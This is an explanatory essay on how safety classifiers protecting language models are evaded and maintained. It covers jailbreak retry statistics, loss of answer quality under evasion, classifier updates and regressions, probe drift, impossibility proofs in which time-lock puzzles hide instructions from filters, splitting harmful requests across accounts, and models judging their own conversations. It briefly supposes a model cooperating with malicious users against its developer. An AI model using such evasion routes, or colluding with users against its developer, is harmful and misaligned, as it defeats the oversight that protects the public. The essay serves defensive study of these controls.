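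A service's customers usually all face the same classifier, so when an expert shares a technique that beats it, people with no skill can use it too. The technique may not work on other models. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. Attackers who publish a technique also risk the developer seeing it and blocking it.

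No set of training examples can include every wording of a harmful request, and attackers only need to find wordings that the classifier misses. An early version of the layered defence protected the model only on requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. But classifiers can generalise beyond their examples, as Anthropic's practical 2025 system did with jailbreak techniques that weren't used to augment its training data. Incomplete training data therefore guarantee that a classifier will miss some harmful requests, but they don't determine how hard those requests are to find.

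### How retries add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. After about 3,000 attempts, it reaches 95%. If the service banned the attacker after 50 attempts, and the attacker couldn't open another account, the chance would stay at about 5%.

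*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) extends the formula to several independent defences and shows that the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of defences. If an attack has to get past two defences that each let through 0.1% of attacks, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance. But real defences often share weaknesses. On Qwen, the adaptive attacker also beat the self-reminder on 73% of the requests where it beat spotlighting.

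Attempts aren't independent either. A request classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked request word for word. Some requests are also much harder to get through than others. As an extreme case, suppose one request in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who picks a request at random and tries it a thousand times has only a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

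Real data show a milder version of this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that each single problem follows the retry formula, but that the average over many problems improves much more slowly, because the hard ones remain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the share of requests on which every try fails is then roughly

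$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 4, which makes the average chance of success on a single try 9%. The simple retry formula would then predict success on more than 99.9% of requests after 100 tries. The Beta model predicts about 73%, rising to 89% after 1,000.

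The researchers tested the model on 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the retry formula to each request's observed success rate gave an average error of 12 percentage points and generally underestimated the danger. If a request fails on all of its first 100 tries, its estimated success rate is zero, so the formula gives it no chance of succeeding however many more tries the attacker makes.

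Bayoumi and colleagues also found lower success rates than the simple formula gives. At 9.7% per try, at least one of ten independent tries against the layered defence on Qwen would succeed 64% of the time, but the attacker succeeded 45% of the time. On Llama, the formula gives 34%, but the attacker succeeded 11.7% of the time.

Attackers can learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. If the chance of success per attempt starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.8%. A universal jailbreak helps even more, because an attacker who has one no longer needs a long search for each new request. In Bayoumi's ten tries, the differences between requests seem to have mattered more than any learning. But Lowd and Meek's search used earlier results to choose later messages, and learning of this kind can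 matter far more over thousands of queries.

### What evasion does to the answer

Getting past a classifier helps an attacker only if the model's answer is still good. The attacker may have to disguise the request, the answer or both, and the model then has to handle the disguise as well as the problem, which can make its answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for this loss of quality.

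In the test by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, one evasion technique cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so the first technique removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. This difference worries the researchers because it suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the technique, so the average loss gives developers little reassurance.

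Later results support this concern. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think at length, partly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised text.

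Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so these averages largely describe attacks that would fail in practice. But the most effective jailbreak got past the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The Anthropic researchers recommend that when developers argue that a model is safe enough to release (a "safety case"), they should not assume that jailbreaks would make it much less capable.

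Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. The loss may be larger when an attacker wants the model to carry out a long task. In a preliminary experiment on one such task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

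## Can updates keep a classifier effective, and what can an update break?

Lowd and Meek's spam filters stayed the same while the attacker probed them, but a developer can update a classifier whenever someone finds a way past it. To do this, the developer has to notice the bypass, collect and label examples of it, retrain the classifier, reset the threshold, test the new version and release it. Each step lengthens the exposure window, which is the time between an attacker finding a working jailbreak and the developer fixing it.

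*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the hours for most of these steps in a commercial product. The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies sells a classifier that checks the inputs and outputs of its customers' chatbots. Its staff spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in 5 hours, checking and selecting them takes 3 hours, and training takes 6. The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second round of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same work. Between April and June 2026, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

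Those hours are counted only from when someone has found the threat. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* warns that periodic checks may take days or weeks to reveal a failing classifier. Sangfor hears about misses from customers, its own red team, research papers and security forums. It also searches its traffic for conversations unlike the training data, and alerts staff when at least 30 such conversations form a cluster. In the earlier example of a service that misses 5 harmful exchanges a day, a cluster would take at least six days to form, even if all the misses were of the same new kind.

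### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a classifier becomes outdated if nobody updates it. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat, all dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were built from 76 usable prompts found on a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. To simulate how people would have used these prompts, the researchers drew ten at random for each day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes, and paired each with a different harmful request. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums, and the researchers checked and relabelled them by hand.

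Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on the first month of data and then not updated. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining every week would fix this, but people would have to label each week's prompts. The researchers tried self-training instead, in which the classifier's own predictions serve as labels. If $D_0$ is the hand-labelled first month, $X_j$ the set of prompts that arrive in week $j$, and $f_j$ the classifier in use that week, the next classifier is

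$$f_{k+1} = \text{Train}\Bigl(D_0 \cup \bigcup_{j=1}^{k} \{(x, f_j(x)) : x \in X_j\}\Bigr).$$

This works if jailbreaks change gradually. The current classifier still labels a slightly altered jailbreak correctly, though with less confidence. Training on that example makes the next classifier more confident about it, and so more likely to label the next small alteration correctly.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each method caught over the whole period.

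| Method | One month of labelled data, 0.1% false positives | One week of labelled data, 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Weekly retraining with human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Weekly retraining with the classifier's own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |

Self-training did as well as having people label every prompt when it started with a month of labelled data. When it started with one week, it did worse and couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly reduced its catch rate to 95.6%, hardly better than no retraining. At a looser limit of 1% false positives, weekly self-training from one week of labels caught 97.5%, slightly less than the 98.0% caught without retraining. The researchers ran these smaller comparisons only once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

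Even with the best result, a false positive rate of 0.1%, the large service in the example with 10 million daily exchanges would wrongly block about 10,000 requests a day, twice as many as before.

The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. The jailbreaks of 2023 changed as developers trained their chatbots to resist the old ones, and nobody was trying to get past this classifier. Attackers who actively probe a classifier could cause much faster drift, so the 99.7% is probably too optimistic for that case.

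A more basic problem with self-training is that it can reinforce a detector's failure to recognize new kinds of attack. The researchers tested their detector on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that were not in the dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, it caught only 10% from one family and 14% from the other. It would label the rest as harmless, then train on those wrong labels in the next round.

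To find such attacks, the researchers built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does to the model. It runs only on prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. It separates the jailbreak from the request, tries the same jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks in the two families. It cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it can supply the examples needed for a repair.

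### Learning from one example

Once a developer has noticed a jailbreak, a few examples of it may be enough to train a classifier to block it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known attack strategies. They started with one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write about 1,000 variations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta, on the variations and on harmless requests.

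Averaged over three guarded models, including GPT-4o, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold for attacks using modified versions of them. Much of this drop came from the generated variations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the variations and about 1.3% of the time with all 1,000 per strategy.

The modified attacks still belonged to the six known strategies, so the 15-fold figure doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They think rapid repair suits harms that require prolonged use of a jailbroken model, but the repair would come too late if a single answer could do serious damage.

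Later work also tried to automate the detection of new threats. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a small classifier that flags prompts unlike its training data and then learns from them. It typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance against a new jailbreak. But harmful content in ordinary language doesn't look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation, it flagged neither, so it learned nothing about them. Sangfor's process, which starts from threats that people have confirmed, learned both.

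### What an update can break

A retrained classifier can be better overall and still miss attacks that the old version blocked. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips. For $N$ test cases with correct labels $y_i$, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat y_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\bigr),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is a version's prediction and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer tests two versions on 1,000 known attacks. The old version misses 10 and the new one misses 5, but the old version blocked all 5 of those.

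| | New version blocks | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version blocks** | 985 | 5 |
| **Old version misses** | 10 | 0 |

The miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, and the negative flip rate is 0.5%. The new miss rate is always the old one plus the negative flips minus the repaired cases, here $1\% + 0.5\% - 1\%$. A developer who compares only the totals would see an improvement, but an attacker with a collection of old jailbreaks would find five of them working again. Retrying old jailbreaks after every update takes little effort.

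In this example, the developer could run both versions and block any request that either one flags. Since they miss different attacks, the pair would stop all 1,000. But their false positives would also add up. If each version flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the pair could block up to 0.1%.

Other remedies change the training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists training the new model to imitate the old one, combining several models, and limiting the negative flip rate during training. These remedies can conflict with the purpose of the update. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, and protecting the old categories can make the model worse at the new ones. An update can also make a model less robust on cases where the old one was robust, according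 to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024).

Ming and colleagues report scores for seven successive versions of a deployed safety classifier. They use the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful cases caught, $FP$ the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of misses. Sangfor releases an update if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because each version only has to match the one before it, small losses could add up over several updates. That didn't happen in the six updates they describe. On tests drawn from customer traffic, no score on a learned threat fell more than 1.5 points below its first value. On a separate test built from a published attack, one score fell by 2.3 points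 and recovered in the next update. On one public benchmark, the score fell by 4 points after the classifier learned about gambling, and most of that came back in the next update. These scores can't rule out negative flips, though, because F1 can stay the same while the missed cases change.

### Forgetting and bad feedback

Models trained only on new data often lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier on ten kinds of jailbreak and tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful. When they retrained all its parameters, it caught every test jailbreak but had an F1 score of only 80% on the ordinary prompts. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, it caught 99% of the jailbreaks on average and had an F1 score of 85% on the ordinary prompts.

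The fully retrained classifier's 80% may overstate how well it works, because a classifier that flagged all 954 prompts would score $2 \times 640 / (2 \times 640 + 314)$, or 80.3%. The retrained classifier may have learned to flag nearly everything, which would be unsurprising because every example in its updates was a jailbreak.

Sangfor avoids this by starting each update from the same base model and training it on saved examples from every past threat, along with harmless ones. If an update goes wrong, the company can discard it and keep the previous version.

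Feedback from users can also damage a classifier. Attackers could report correct blocks as mistakes, and honest users will disagree about borderline cases. *LiSA* (2026) proposes leaving the base classifier unchanged and storing lessons from user reports in a separate memory. A general rule in that memory takes effect only when enough evidence supports it, while conflicting reports produce narrower rules for similar cases. Sangfor has staff confirm every threat before it is used for training, to make it harder for attackers to poison the data.

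### When the guarded model changes

An activation probe reads the guarded model's internal activations, so it can stop working when the model is updated, even if the probe itself is unchanged. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and retested the original probes. The study measures probe quality by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a harmful request, higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

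Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests and left about 14% of the probes too inaccurate to use. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests on probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, and 8% for probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.

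Most of the probes were easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, then used the results to convert the new activations into the form the probe was trained on. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC, which is a fairly low standard, but the probes for personal information typically recovered more than 90% of it.

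Duan's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the updates didn't change its architecture. When a developer replaces the guarded model with a new generation, the old and new activations may not correspond so simply. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations relative to a set of reference points, so that a probe trained on one model might work on another.

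### A better classifier or a different threshold?

When an update reduces wrongly blocked requests, the cause may be a better classifier or just a looser threshold. Loosening the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, whereas a better classifier has fewer misses at the same false positive rate. One can distinguish the two by holding one error rate fixed and comparing the other. Peng and colleagues did this by resetting the threshold after retraining so that the system would refuse about as many harmless requests as before. Successful attacks still fell, so the improvement was real, although some of it may have come from training the classifier on the same kind of harmless requests used to measure refusals.

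If an update reduces both the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones flagged, a threshold change can't be the whole explanation. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful requests in one style of role-play but flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update for that threat, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones.

Developers still have to choose a point on the curve. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising the weighted error described earlier, which is proportional to

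$$50f + 5m,$$

where $f$ is the false positive rate on ordinary requests and $m$ is the miss rate on short attack requests. At the best threshold, the slope of the curve is $dm/df = -50/5 = -10$. In other words, the developer accepts up to ten more percentage points of misses to remove one percentage point of false positives. With thresholds chosen this way, replacing a simple averaging probe with the best design reduced the weighted error on test data from 6.4% to 2.5%. Different weights would have moved the thresholds without making any of the probes better.

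### Do updates make classifiers looser?

Kramár and colleagues chose their weights openly, but feedback could also make a classifier looser. People complain when a classifier blocks a harmless request, but an attacker has no reason to report a harmful one that gets through. Suppose 1% of the 5,000 wrongly blocked users in the example report the problem. The developer then gets 50 reports a day from them and none about the 5 misses, so retraining on these reports alone would only teach the classifier to allow more.

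Finding missed attacks in the logs is also difficult, because attacks are rare. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* suggests testing whole batches of prompts for differences from normal use.

Red teaming and bounties are the usual answer to this problem, because they pay people to report misses. The four bounty programmes that Cunningham and colleagues describe found 21 serious weaknesses in total. A large service might get far more complaints than that about false positives, but it doesn't need as many reports of misses, because the method of Peng and colleagues can produce 1,000 training examples from a single reported jailbreak.

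Some misses also lead to complaints. A bank using Sangfor's classifier might report that it lets through requests for help with gambling, because the bank is responsible for what its chatbot says. With a public chatbot, often no one has a reason to report a miss, since the person who receives the harmful answer wanted it.

Updates can also make a classifier stricter. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier only on jailbreaks, and it apparently blocked too much. When Sangfor's classifier needs a second round of training, the company penalises misses more heavily than false positives. In 2026, Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifiers and relaxed those for biology. A developer can offset the pressure to loosen a classifier through the examples it collects and the weight it gives to each kind of error.

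Misses that nobody reports are harder to correct for. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests, as a reasonable guess rather than a finding, that some well-funded groups may be saving their jailbreaks until more capable models are available. If this is right, the attacks in a developer's logs are weaker than the ones the developer will eventually face. Monitoring can't detect a jailbreak that nobody has used, although a paid tester might discover the same one independently.

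## Can a small classifier guard a model that keeps getting stronger?

Updating a classifier trains it on known jailbreaks, but doesn't make it as capable as the model it guards. A classifier has to read every exchange, so developers usually use a smaller, weaker model to keep running costs down. The guarded model may therefore be able to follow a request that the classifier can't interpret. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text, so this gap could widen with each generation.

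A weaker model can still catch many of a stronger model's dangerous answers, because recognising a dangerous answer takes less skill than writing one. A small classifier may tell that an answer is about making a virus more transmissible, even if it couldn't have worked out the method itself. The person who asked also has to be able to read the answer, which limits how obscure it can be.

Developers can also reserve their strongest classifier for suspicious exchanges, as Anthropic does with its two-stage cascade. But the second stage only checks exchanges that the first one flags, so if the first flags 90% of harmful exchanges, the pair misses at least 10%. Activation probes narrow the gap at the first stage because they use the guarded model's own processing of the text, but Google's probes still missed many disguised requests.

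### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a filter can't reliably block harmful prompts if it reads only the prompt, has no access to the model's internals, and runs much faster than the model.

Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little time to make but a fixed, much longer time to open. One such puzzle uses a number $n$ that is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$. To open it, someone has to compute

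$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which is the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$, take the remainder and repeat this $t$ times. The maker knows the primes and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

Suppose $p = 5$, $q = 7$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, which is 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 24, gets a remainder of 16, and then needs only four squarings to compute $2^{16}$. If the primes were very large and $t$ were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, one after another, while the maker would need at most a few thousand steps.

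The theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues show that there is then a model, and a source of harmful prompts, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The harmful prompts look like the innocent ones, but each conceals a puzzle with a harmful instruction inside. The model has time to open the puzzle and the filter doesn't. If the filter blocks a share $f$ of the innocent prompts and misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones, then

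$$m \ge 1 - f - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would miss about 99% of the harmful ones, which is no better than blocking prompts at random.

The result assumes that nobody can open the puzzle quickly, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. A large quantum computer would break the version above, though researchers have built other puzzles on mathematical problems that may resist quantum computers.

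The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. The researchers acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it searches ordinary text for hidden puzzles and follows whatever it finds, but they argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This possibility is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbreakable, but a developer can't infer from it how often a filter will fail on an actual model.

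The main theorem covers only filters that read prompts. If the model's answer to a concealed request is in plain language, a classifier that reads the answer could still catch it. The theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the model's internals after the model has done the slow computation.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filtering answers, which applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. In it, whether an answer is harmful depends on a puzzle that is too hard for the filter to solve. This is closer to the researchers' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the harm is hard for anyone to foresee, than to a weapons recipe, which anyone who wants to follow it has to be able to read.

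Two further theorems assume that the model cooperates with malicious users through a secret or public key. They rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions and rule out more powerful filters, but they matter mainly if the model is working against its developer.

An obvious remedy is to make the filter as capable as the model. The researchers object that a developer with such a filter could use it instead of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. They raise this objection to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a cautious "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for other systems. The objection applies less to companies like Anthropic, which use small classifiers mainly to save money. A company can afford to have a strong model judge a small share of its traffic, or to have the guarded model judge itself if that costs little.

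### When harmless answers add up to harm

Even a classifier as capable as the guarded model can judge only what it sees. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that someone can request parts of a harmful product in separate conversations and then assemble them. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the parts and $S$ is the way they fit together, the harmful result is

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

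Malicious software may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can judge every function correctly and still fail to prevent someone from obtaining the complete malware.

But the attacker has to know $S$ or learn it from the model. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with letters of the alphabet. An attacker can assemble a forbidden text from single letters only if they already have the text, so they learn nothing new from the model. The danger is therefore greatest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. A novice who needs help at every step of making a weapon probably doesn't know how to divide the work into harmless questions, while an expert who does know needs less help.

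The paper also proves a stricter limit on filters that read only answers. If a user may have told the model to encode its answer in a way the filter doesn't know, any harmless-looking text could stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or block everything. The researchers acknowledge that this proof doesn't cover checks that also read the request, such as exchange classifiers. Users could still cause harm by combining answers that these checks allow.

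Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer-security problem, with user monitoring and access controls. Monitoring a customer's conversations together can reveal a pattern that no single exchange shows. Let $\pi$ be the share of customers who are working on something harmful, and let $\ell_i$ be how many times more likely exchange $i$ is to come from one of them than from an innocent customer. If the exchanges are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that a customer is harmful are

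$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \ell_1 \times \ell_2 \times \cdots \times \ell_n.$$

Suppose one customer in 100,000 is harmful and each suspicious exchange triples the odds. After one exchange, the odds are 3 to 100,000. After ten, they are about 59,000 to 100,000, a probability of 37%, which is clearly high enough to justify a review. But if the customer spreads the ten exchanges over ten accounts, the odds for each account are only 3 to 100,000 unless the developer can link the accounts.

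Anthropic has found real misuse operations by looking beyond single exchanges. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. Because these are only the cases Anthropic found, they can't show what share of misuse it missed. Almost all of them involved models weaker than Fable 5.

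Companies that copy Claude often spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data these companies collect by 90% to 99%. But copying a model takes enormous numbers of answers. Someone with a harmful project might need only 50, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic could spot a person who asks so few questions.

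Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, which makes it hard to look for patterns. In November 2026, the company released a public test version of a tool for these customers. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), the tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. Such tools don't help if an attacker divides the questions among several companies' models, since each company sees only its own share.

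### Can a classifier separate defence from attack?

In cybersecurity, the same request can help both attackers and defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* (June 2026), a weekly commentary on AI, that this makes the classifier's task impossible. He was responding to a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that, in his account, exposed only flaws weaker models could also find. A model that is good at securing code has to be good at finding weaknesses in it, and a repair reveals where the weakness was. "You cannot draw this level of distinction between offensive and defensive capability," he wrote. In his view, developers have to either let such requests through or broadly take away the model's ability to code.

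His argument is strongest where attackers and defenders send the same text. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day to repair code, and ten of them come from attackers who want to learn about the flaws. If nothing in the wording distinguishes those ten, a classifier that blocks a share $f$ of all requests will miss a share $m = 1 - f$ of the attackers' requests. Blocking half would stop about five requests from attackers and 500,000 from other people. The trade-off is almost the same as in Ball's theorem, but here a more capable classifier wouldn't help, because the text contains nothing that could identify the attackers.

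Anthropic blocks requests for working exploits, along with some similar requests as a safety margin, and allows most ordinary programming. An attacker who gets only a fix for a flaw still has to work out how to exploit it. That step may stop a novice, though an expert could do it alone or with another model. When a classifier wrongly blocks a defender, the fallback model can often still help.

How wide the margin should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $C$ be the cost of blocking a harmless request, $H$ the cost of letting a harmful one through, and $p$ the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

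$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false positive, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a stronger model makes a miss ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. The classifier then has to block many more harmless requests, even if it is just as accurate as before. According to Understanding AI, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's for roughly this reason, since without them Fable 5 would have the same hacking abilities as Mythos. But false positives can also become more harmful, because a blocked defender loses more when the guarded model is further ahead of its fallback.

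Mowshowitz is right that, even with the safety margin, no classifier can allow all defensive work and leak nothing. But a leak that leaves the attacker with hard work to do is less serious than a finished exploit, and it may add almost no danger if weaker models can find the same flaw. Developers can also use information that isn't in the text of a request. A company that has verified a customer's identity and knows whose code the customer may test can treat two identical requests differently, as Anthropic does when it gives trusted partners access to Mythos.

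The overlap is also smaller in some subjects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions caught 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives. Nuclear engineering coursework may be easier to tell apart from a weapons project than a security repair is from preparation for an attack. But the test was easier than real use, where weapons questions are rare. The classifier's overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three quarters of the test examples were about weapons.

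### Are general models better judges?

If misuse detection requires broad understanding, large general models should be better at it than small products designed for the task. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 study from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, tested this. The researchers wrote 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 variations in the style of known jailbreaks. They gave the prompts to specialised products such as LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, and asked general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, to classify each one as harmful or benign.

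The general models did better overall. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught no plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Some products had apparently learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak instead of its content, so they would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was written in that style.

The researchers ranked the systems by a score that gives a quarter of the weight to catching plain harmful prompts, a quarter to catching disguised ones, and half to not flagging plain harmless ones. A system that flags nothing therefore gets half the maximum score. One commenter on the study suspected that the harmless prompts were too obviously harmless to reveal whether the general models flag too much, in which case the ranking may overrate those models.

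The comparison was also a little unfair to the products, because some are designed to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. And the study doesn't show that model size alone explains the difference. Another commenter, who had worked on a separate study of layered defences, reported that general models beat specialised ones of similar size, even after adjusting for false positives. A small classifier built from a good general model might therefore do much better than these products. Anthropic builds its classifiers this way, but they weren't available for the researchers to test.

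The study also found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses and classifications disagreed on about 30% of prompts, and those of Mistral Large and Grok-2 disagreed on more than half, though these figures also include requests that a model called harmless but refused. A jailbroken model may therefore still be able to recognise a harmful request, so asking it to classify requests separately could catch some that it fails to refuse.

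A commenter objected that having a model monitor itself would roughly double the computation for every exchange, which few companies would pay for. The researchers suggested using a cheaper model from the same family and guessed that this would add about 10%, but they hadn't tried it.

### A model that judges its own conversations

Anthropic found a way to have a model check itself with much less computation. Zhang and colleagues published this self-assessment method in October 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude generates an assessment of whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. Claude doesn't have to reread the conversation because the results of processing it are still in memory. The check adds less than 2% to the computation, according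 to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the work, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026).

Fable 5 flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 78% of all potentially harmful ones. Both percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier caught 90% of all harmful conversations, Fable 5 could have caught between 70% and 80% of them, depending on how many of the remaining 10% it flagged.

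Self-assessment may scale because the judge improves along with the guarded model. If Claude can decode a disguised request well enough to answer it, it should also be able to recognise what the request was about. 凤凰网 describes a comparison of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The skill also carries over to subjects missing from the training data. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud, the catch rate for the removed subject hardly fell.

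Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was given the full safety rules. It then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for, among other things, assigning the right category and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's. Claude may therefore miss the same things Mythos Preview misses. Relying on a stronger model also complicates the claim about scaling, since the strongest model in a family has no stronger one to learn from.

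Another weakness is that Claude isn't an independent judge of its own answers. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, the software developer O'Shei (2026) points out that small classifiers may lack understanding, but whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate doesn't automatically affect them. A jailbreak that misleads Claude while it answers may still mislead it when it reviews the answer. He expects companies to keep separate controls as well.

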